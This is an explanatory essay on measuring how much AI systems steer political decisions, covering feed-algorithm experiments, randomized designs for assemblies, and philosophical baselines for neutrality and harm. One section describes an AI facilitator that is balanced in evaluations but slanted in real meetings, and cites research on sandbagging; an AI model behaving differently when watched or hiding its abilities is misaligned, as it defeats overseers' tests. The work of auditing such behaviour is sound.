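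For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the chronological feed raised the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. Polarization did not change significantly. The experiment measured only what happens when people who are used to the algorithm lose it, so it does not show that the algorithm has no effect on political attitudes.

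Both arms of the experiment were also less clear-cut than their names suggest. According to *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a blog post reviewing the results, it is unclear how much of the ranking system the chronological arm turned off, since an early filter might still have removed spam. The control arm changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% at that time.

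Guess and colleagues reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been only about 22% lower, because 0.591 / 0.76 is 0.78. This correction is rough, since the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and cover slightly different periods. It still suggests that nearly half of the reported difference could come from a change to the control arm that the study did not report. Anyone testing a commercial AI model faces the same risk.

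In 2023, when X users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 of them to one or the other for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people who started on the algorithm, switching it off moved the index only 0.02, also in a conservative direction. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.02 and a full reversal of −0.12.

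Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the effects of an algorithm used earlier. Differences between the two initial groups might also explain the asymmetry, since the 24% who had been using the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Reweighting the data for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not rule out the influence of unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

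Because of this asymmetry, switching an AI off for a month to see whether votes change is an unreliable way to audit its influence. A council whose AI has written every briefing for two years may keep the same opinions and the same idea of which options are serious. If the audit found no change, it would show that removing the AI had little effect, but introducing it could still have had a large one.

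Newer experiments use different comparisons. On Bluesky, whose open design lets outsiders build feeds, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). A feed ranked for engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. A third feed, which gave less weight to very frequent posters and toxic posts, cut exposure to toxic content relative to the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed the platform more after the election. Without the third feed, the increase in outrage would have seemed an unavoidable effect of ranking.

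Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, kept X's algorithm in place for 1,256 people but used a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in their feeds. Feelings toward the other party changed within ten days. Replacing the whole algorithm with a chronological feed had not detectably changed such feelings on Facebook, Instagram or X, perhaps because it changes many things at once and their effects can cancel out. This is a reason to test an AI that writes briefings by changing one feature at a time, as well as by comparing results with and without the AI.

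### Introducing the AI in random order

Officials may refuse to run a holdout, which permanently denies some people the AI, but they may accept a queue. If a region introduces an AI assistant in ten districts each month, in an order set by lottery, the districts still waiting act as controls. The estimate is a difference-in-differences, as in a deliberative poll that surveys its control group twice.

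The comparison goes wrong if districts that already have the AI serve as controls for later ones. Suppose the AI raises support for plan A by three points in its first month and two more in its second. In the second month, support rises by three points in the districts that have just received the AI and by two in the early ones. Subtracting the early districts' rise from the new districts' rise gives an effect of one point, when the true first-month effect is three. Researchers should compare new districts only with districts that have no AI yet, which is impossible once every district has it.

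For a referendum, the last group of districts must wait until after polling day to get the AI. Officials must also stick to the lottery. If they start with the districts where they expect the fewest complaints, the estimate of the AI's influence will also include the effects of whatever made those districts easy.

### Encouraging people to use it

Nobody can make citizens use an assistant or stop them from using one that is public, but researchers can randomize an invitation. Suppose a letter goes to a random half of voters. Of those who get it, 40% use the assistant and 49.5% support plan A. Of those who don't, 10% use it and 48% support plan A. As with people who decline a place at a deliberative poll, researchers divide the difference in support by the difference in use:

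Effect on people who respond to the letter = (49.5 − 48) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 5 points

The 5 points apply to the 30% of voters who use the assistant only because of the letter. The design gives no estimate for the 10% who would use it anyway, who may be the keenest users. The design also fails if the letter itself affects votes. A letter with the words "Not sure about plan B? Ask our assistant" would affect votes even if nobody clicked the link.

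A study needs more people when fewer of them do as assigned. With a 30-point difference in use between groups, it needs about eleven times as many people as it would if everyone complied (1/0.3²). Gauthier and colleagues largely avoided this problem by paying people to stay on their assigned feed. About 89% of the users whose browsers they could check complied, and 85% of the full sample reported doing so. Comparing people by assignment therefore gave nearly the same answer as estimating the effect on those who complied.

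### Running several assemblies at once

An AI facilitator affects everyone in the room, so no individual there can serve as a control. A council can instead draw several assemblies by lot from the same population, give them the same question and randomly choose which ones get the AI. This is the only design in the table that measures a group's decision directly.

With the table effects assumed earlier, the standard deviation of plan A's vote count between 99-member assemblies would be about eight votes. An experiment with eight assemblies, four with the AI and four without, could reliably detect only a shift of 16 votes or more, well above the five votes that the invented AI adds.

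The assemblies must also take the question equally seriously. If only one has the power to decide, its members may read more carefully and listen to lobbyists who ignore the other assemblies. One solution is to announce that a lottery, held after all the assemblies have voted, will choose which decision counts.

### Replaying the discussion

*Replay* uses the record of one real meeting. Researchers give the discussion up to, say, 10:00 to a different model, or to the same model with a different prompt, and record the message it writes. If the real facilitator left out plan B's main saving but 95 of 100 replays include it, the omission was unusual and worth explaining. Replay is inexpensive and needs no new participants.

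Replay shows what the AI would have written, given that exact discussion, but not what the group would have decided. Once a replayed message differs from the original, the members' recorded replies respond to a message that is no longer in the discussion. Estimating the group's decision then means simulating the members, usually with another language model.

A simulation can match the real vote and still be wrong about the AI's influence. Suppose simulated members give plan A 52 votes with the AI, as in the real meeting, and 42 without it. Only the 52 can be checked against a real vote. If the true figure without the AI is 47, the simulated effect is 10 votes when the real one is 5. This would happen if simulated voters were easier to persuade than people, which is plausible for models trained to be agreeable. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats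 a significant shift in either human or model opinions as a sign of successful persuasion. Shifts in model opinions are evidence about voters only if models and people shift by similar amounts.

A better test is to simulate an experiment that researchers have already run on people and compare the two effects. If simulated participants moved eight points where real ones moved four, researchers could halve the simulated effect for the assembly. This assumes the ratio is the same for a new topic, a new AI and a live group. Simulations are probably more reliable for ranking two prompts than for estimating the size of either one's effect. Even the ranking can be wrong if one prompt's style particularly sways the simulated members, or if they lean the same way as the facilitator because the same model plays both parts.

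### When the control group has its own AI

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven worldwide. A group of nine people drawn at random from the world's population would include at least one of these users about three times in four. This estimate excludes people who use only other companies' chatbots. Increasingly, a group described as "without AI" includes people who use AI that the experimenter didn't supply.

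If members of the assembly without an AI facilitator ask chatbots about both plans at lunch, and support for plan A there ends at 49 instead of 47, the facilitator's measured effect falls from five votes to three. Three is the right figure for a council deciding whether to buy a facilitator for people who already have chatbots, but it understates how much AI in general changed the decision. If the chatbots and the facilitator run on the same model, any bias they share toward one plan will partly cancel out of the comparison.

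Researchers can keep a control group off chatbots for an afternoon by collecting phones at the door, but not for a whole campaign. Over longer periods, they can pay a random half of the control group to avoid chatbots, record everyone's use, and analyse the result as an encouragement design. If they do neither, they should call the baseline "usual access to chatbots" and report how many people used one.

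### When the AI can tell it is a test

A test measurement applies to the real vote only if the AI behaves the same way in both. An AI facilitator might give balanced summaries in an obvious evaluation and slanted ones in an ordinary meeting, either because of its training or as a strategy. Shanghai AI Lab examined a related problem, *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms during an evaluation to hide its abilities. It tested models available by July 2025 and judged the risk of strategic deception and scheming, which includes sandbagging, to be manageable for most of them, but some reasoning models fell into the band that calls for stronger safeguards. Those models are now old, and even a model that never hides its abilities could write more carefully when a prompt looks like an exam.

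Replay is the design most at risk of the model behaving differently than it did in the real meeting, because a transcript pasted into a prompt may look nothing like a live meeting. Researchers can check for this by replaying the original model with its original prompt many times. The messages it sent in the real meeting should be typical of the replayed ones. If the live summaries favoured plan A more than nearly all of the replayed ones did, the replay doesn't represent the meeting, whatever the reason. Holdouts and staggered introductions are safer, because the random assignment happens outside the model and the AI's conversations with voters are real.

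### From a paid survey to an election

Most measurements of AI persuasion come from people paid to read or chat. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide real persuasion into two steps, in which a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Paid surveys measure only the second step.

In their first experiment, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for an immigration policy, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot's instructions drew on training materials for persuasive conversations, including door-to-door canvassing. The chatbot moved support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video moved it by 0.35. After five weeks, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. A second experiment, with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds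 and a newer Claude model, again found no advantage for the chatbot.

The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would survive if the video were a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. For chatbots, the difficulty is getting people to talk to them. The researchers paid for an advertisement offering people on Meta's platforms $1 to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. If each of those 73 moved by the five points that lasted in the survey, the average person who saw the advertisement would have moved by about 0.04 points.

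Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per extra vote, compared with $100 for advertising. That ranking depends on their assumption that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect, the lowest expert answer, while chatbots keep 100%. With the median answer of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per vote, and it would be cheaper than chatbots at anything above roughly 2%. The firmer result is that chatbots are limited in scale, since few people accept an invitation to talk politics with one.

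The city's voluntary assistant faces the same obstacle, since it could raise support for plan A by five points across the whole electorate only if nearly everyone used it or heard from someone who had. An AI facilitator avoids this obstacle because all nine members of a table hear it, whether or not they would have chosen to. Its effect in a real assembly may therefore be closer to the survey figure than a campaign chatbot's would be, although members who will live with plan A may be harder to persuade than people paid a few dollars to fill in a questionnaire.

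## Is there a neutral baseline for measuring steering?

The assembly's AI facilitator steered the vote toward plan A if we compare plan A's 52 votes with the no-AI result of 47, but toward plan B if we compare them with plan A's support of 54 before the discussion. A *neutral* baseline would favour neither plan, so any departure from it would count as steering without further argument. There is a good case that no such baseline exists.

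### The argument that none exists

1. Any briefing or summary leaves things out and puts the rest in some order, so it influences its readers.
2. A group without an AI still has a chair, a briefing and an agenda, which influence its members too.
3. Members' opinions before the discussion may be barely formed, so they are a poor fixed point to measure from.
4. An average over many framings depends on who chose the framings and how often each one appears.
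5. Every candidate baseline therefore contains somebody's choices. Calling one of them neutral means approving those choices, which is a value judgement.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this case in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no point between left and right is neutral, because moderate views are a political position too. They also argue that doing nothing favours the stronger side, as when a country stays neutral in a war, and that the ideal of neutrality itself rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They add that a language model's answers vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer. An assembly hears only one set of summaries, so it could get a biased one.

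### Do the premises hold?

A briefing has to leave things out, but some omissions matter much more than others. Leaving out plan B's main saving will probably move more votes than leaving out its architect's name. Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The need to select rules out a perfectly neutral briefing, but one briefing can still be more neutral than another. Ordering is easier to deal with. The assembly still has to hear one plan first, but the organisers can toss a coin to decide which.

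A group without an AI is already under some influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donor forms, where registering people unless they object greatly increases the number of donors, because people tend to stay with the default. Just as a form needs some rule for people who leave it blank, a meeting has to be run in some way.

But the meeting without an AI can be a useful baseline even if it isn't neutral. The 47 is an estimate of what would have happened without the AI, and it can be accurate even if that meeting would have been slanted. Suppose the usual chair always gives plan B's supporters the last word, which costs plan A five votes, and the AI gives both sides equal time. The AI's effect is still +5, all of it from removing the chair's slant. The +5 measures what the AI changed, but it isn't evidence that the AI is biased.

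People have more fully formed opinions on some topics than others, as the New Haven deliberative poll suggested. A survey taken before the discussion is therefore a weak baseline for an obscure plan and a better one for a familiar dispute. Organisers can check how stable opinions are by asking the same question twice before the meeting. A randomized comparison avoids this problem because tables with and without the AI start with equally unformed opinions.

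Even if members held firm opinions, "no change" would not be a neutral result. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) call an AI that never persuades anyone on a political question pathological, because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change the user's mind. If one plan has better arguments, a good facilitator should leave members more favourable to it.

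An average over framings depends on who chose the framings, but the gap between two particular framings doesn't, as we saw earlier with the pool of versions.

So the premises are mostly true, and they show that calling a baseline neutral is a value judgement, but they don't show that an AI's influence can't be measured. A train can move at 100 km/h relative to the platform and stand still relative to the train beside it, and both are facts. Similarly, "the AI added five votes to plan A, compared with no AI" is true or false whether or not a meeting without an AI is neutral. But no fact determines which comparison should be called *the* steering, without naming a baseline.

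This matters when, for example, a council is choosing between the assembly's facilitator and a rival AI that would leave plan A with 49 votes.

| Baseline | Current AI (52 votes) | Rival AI (49 votes) | Which moves the vote less |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (47) | +5 | +2 | Rival |
| Human facilitators (50) | +2 | −1 | Rival |
| Before discussion (54) | −2 | −5 | Current |

The two AIs differ by three votes in every row, so an experiment can establish that difference without any of these baselines. But a council that wants to choose the AI that steers least has to pick a baseline first.

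### The same problem in theories of coercion

Philosophers had a similar problem distinguishing threats from offers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most follow Robert Nozick's 1969 essay in comparing a proposal with a baseline. A threat would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but could be an offer from a drug company, because the customer would die without the drug anyway.

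Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what people are entitled to. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what will probably happen, because the slave gains, but a threat if the baseline is what anyone is entitled to, which is not being beaten.

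The choice of baseline also matters when the usual chair favours plan B. Suppose plan A gets 52 votes with the AI and would probably have got 47 with the usual chair. Compared with the usual chair's meeting, the AI adds five votes. But if members were entitled to a meeting with equal time for both sides, and plan A would also have got 52 votes there, the AI adds none compared with that meeting.

When the two baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr suggested letting the recipient's preferences decide in every case. But customers would presumably prefer free electricity, so by that standard a company would be coercing them if it threatened to cut off those who don't pay. An assembly would have this problem too, because supporters of plans A and B prefer different baselines. *Coercion (2026)*, a course handout, describes another objection, by Harry Frankfurt.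 A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than normal, but has only made them a poorer offer.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* treats as the current standard, compares a proposal with how the recipient ought to be treated. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, he also thought that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue.

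David Zimmerman describes an employer who offers destitute people on an island a tiny wage while preventing them from building boats to leave. The wage is better than nothing, but Zimmerman compares it with what the islanders could get if the employer stopped interfering. By the same reasoning, an organisation that dismissed its trained facilitators to make room for an AI should not measure the AI only against a meeting with no facilitator, because the organisation created that alternative.

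Other philosophers don't use a baseline. Mitchell Berman, for example, asks whether it would be wrong to do what the coercer threatens to do. An auditor could similarly ignore the votes and check whether the facilitator hid or distorted any arguments. That check is worth doing, but it doesn't measure how many votes the facilitator changed, and an honest facilitator might change more than a dishonest one.

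### Defaults in theories of harm

Theories of harm make the role of the baseline explicit. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give each outcome a number for how good it is for the person affected, called its *utility*, and add a *default* utility d. Roughly, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome's utility is below d.
- The act, instead of some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

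In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a diner considers tipping a waiter and decides against it. The waiter would have been better off with the tip, so the second condition holds. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it is reasonable to set the default utility d to the waiter's utility with a tip, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, d is the waiter's utility without one, so there is no harm, even though the actions and consequences are the same. Beckers and colleagues see this dependence on the default as a strength because it shows what people disagree about.

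The definition also gives different answers for the assembly. Suppose the utility for plan B's supporters is the number of votes plan B gets. Plan B gets 47 votes with the AI and would have gotten 52 without it, so the second condition holds.

| Default for plan B | Is 47 below the default? | Did the AI harm plan B's supporters? |
|---|---|---|
| Support before discussion (45) | No | No |
| Votes with human facilitators (49) | Yes | Yes |
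| Votes with no AI (52) | Yes | Yes |

People may also disagree about which alternatives existed. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer had given the car two options, swerving or carrying on into a worse crash, so it can argue that swerving was justified. Bob says the car could have alerted him, and that he would have avoided both collisions. Similarly, an organiser may defend using an AI facilitator by saying the only alternative was no facilitator, while a member may ask why nobody hired a trained one.

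Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. They hold that the analyst has to specify this action, just as someone estimating the effect of a medical treatment has to say what it is compared with. In their view, everyday statements about harm are ambiguous, but the formal definition is precise once it has its inputs. Beckers and colleagues object that anyone who takes the default action then causes no harm by definition. A doctor who prescribes a drug that triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient, even if prescribing it follows the guidelines and so counts as the default. The same loophole would let an organisation that has made an AI facilitator its standard practice declare the AI to be the default and report that its influence is zero.

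### What to use instead

Perfect neutrality may be out of reach, but Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate it, each with drawbacks. In a single answer, an AI can refuse, sidestep the question, present every reasonable view, or answer and label its own bias. Each of these could work for a facilitator in some situations. Refusing to summarise a dispute is safe but doesn't help the group. Presenting every reasonable view makes summaries long and requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Sidestepping can also imply a view. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, an AI that replies only with the current share may seem to endorse it. Labelling bias doesn't remove its influence, since people can still be swayed by a model they know is biased.

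Fisher and colleagues suggest that society as a whole rely on a variety of models with different biases. An assembly could do this by running different models at its 11 tables, so that their leanings partly cancel out. That would work only if the leanings differ, and Fisher and colleagues note that most models at the time leaned liberal.

These methods change what the AI does, but an auditor still needs a baseline to compare it with. The simplest answer is to report the range of effects across all the baselines. In the assembly, the baselines for plan A run from 47 to 54 votes, and the AI's effect runs from −2 to +5. Sometimes the range is enough to show the direction of the effect. If the AI had left plan A with 60 votes, its effect would have been positive against every baseline (+6 to +13). The direction is in dispute only when the result falls between 47 and 54.

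The range depends on which baselines go into it, and anyone can stretch it by adding a far-fetched one, such as a meeting where nobody hears the case for plan A. A sensible rule is to include only alternatives that the organisers could have chosen. The 54 qualifies because the assembly could have voted on arrival. Readers may also mistake the range for a margin of error. Its midpoint, +1.5, has no special meaning, and recruiting more tables would make each estimate more precise without bringing −2 and +5 closer together.

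Another answer is to let the participants choose the baseline. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a system that picks among AI-written group statements by weighing how many people would endorse each one, how well it covers the main clusters of opinion, how well it represents minorities, and how many important criticisms it leaves out. Choosing the weights is a value judgment, so facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on a permitted range for each weight beforehand and sign a "deliberation constitution". Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresented them. The proposal seems to be untested, but such a constitution could also specify the baseline.

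Participants may choose a baseline strategically, and a majority could impose the one that suits its plan. Both risks are smaller if participants choose the baseline before the first survey, when nobody knows which baseline will help which plan. If their representatives can't agree, they can name two baselines and commit to reporting both.

A fair procedure can also replace a neutral outcome as the baseline, as deliberative polls do in DeliberationBench. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, acknowledge that this approach assumes that poll participants changed their opinions mainly for good reasons, such as new information and reflection, and that another random sample would have changed its mind in roughly the same way.

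Somebody still has to choose the polls' briefings and moderators, so a fair procedure only moves the value judgement to choices that people may find easier to agree on. A deliberative poll is also unlikely to exist for a choice between two local plans, and even for national issues the benchmark needs a continual supply of new polls.

### Approval from both sides

To find the neutral answer on a contested issue, Stray and colleagues measure how much each side approves of an AI's possible answers. They keep the answers on the *Pareto frontier*, where no other available answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier where the two sides' approval is closest to equal, which they call the point of *maximum equal approval*.

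The study covered 20 American issues on which values differ, such as abortion and gun control, and defined the sides of each by people's answers to a standard survey question. Each issue had ten questions taken from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to heavily charged. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, all of which have newer successors, answered in their default style. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each, bringing the total to 1,600 answers. The 7,434 participants each read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model wrote it, and rated it on seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The table shows some of the average approval scores, where 0 is strong disagreement with that statement and 1 is strong agreement.

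| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side | Share of issues where it came out as the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

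Grok's row shows why equal approval isn't enough. Its default answers pleased both sides about equally, but the balanced answers pleased both sides more, and Grok's default answers were on the frontier for only 5% of issues. The other four models' default answers got more approval from liberals on average, though not on every issue.

Each side's approval of the balanced answers was only about 8% lower than its approval of answers arguing its own case. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people objecting to the other side appearing at all. One participant saw a balanced answer on school vouchers as biased, writing that "there are not two sides of this coin".

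The study also didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind, so an answer that both sides approve of could still move votes. Stray and colleagues expect misleading arguments to lose approval from the side they hurt, and weak arguments to lose approval from the side they are meant to help. They leave it to future work to test whether their criterion makes answers more accurate. The criterion seems least likely to work when a summary omits an argument that neither side has thought of, because neither side will notice the omission.

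Somebody must also decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule that fixes the number of sides, k, and guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. In the 99-member assembly, the 45 members who support plan B at the start would be guaranteed representation with three sides, where the threshold is 33 members, but not with two, where it is 50. Choosing k is therefore a value judgement, just as choosing a baseline is.

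Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal sides equally preserves the powerful side's advantage. Stray and colleagues reply that the less powerful side is often a minority, and equal approval gives a minority more weight than its numbers would. They add that favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people often dispute which side has more power. They acknowledge that equal approval may not always be the right measure.

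The method could supply a baseline for an assembly. Organisers would have supporters of both plans rate several summaries, then give some tables the summaries with the highest equal approval from both sides. Comparing the votes at those tables with the votes at tables given the AI's ordinary summaries would show how far the AI departs from what both sides accept. If plan A got 49 votes with the approved summaries and 52 with the AI's, the AI's influence relative to this baseline would be +3. This adds one more baseline to the range, with a better claim to be fair than most.

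### Choosing the baseline after the votes are in

Anyone who picks the baseline after seeing the results can make the AI's influence look large or small, even with correct arithmetic. The company that sells the facilitator can report that its result differs from that of trained humans by only two votes. Plan B's campaign can report that the AI added five votes and changed the winner, and someone who thinks the AI is hostile to plan A can report that it lowered that plan's total by two.

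Richens, Beard and Thompson let the analyst restrict a measure of harm to certain causal paths, and Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst extra freedom to tailor the result. An auditor could similarly count only the votes that the AI changed through its wording and leave out those it changed by omitting arguments.

Choosing the baseline after seeing the results also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the AI has no effect compared with any of three baselines, and a researcher tests all three at the 5% level but reports only the most striking result. The chance of a false alarm is then up to 14% (1 − 0.95³).

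The remedy is to choose the baseline before anyone collects data. The plan should state the question the organisers want to answer, the main baseline that follows from it, any other baselines the researchers will report, and who chose them. A council deciding whether to replace its human facilitators with an AI would name those facilitators as the main baseline, and would have to explain why if it later publicised the comparison with no AI instead.

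Fixing the baseline early does not make it neutral, because a company that has run private pilots may already know which comparison makes its product look good. The plan should therefore disclose any pilot results, and supporters of both options should have a say in it. If the plan becomes impossible to follow, for example because the human facilitators quit a week before the meeting, the researchers can use another baseline, as long as they report that they chose it late and why.
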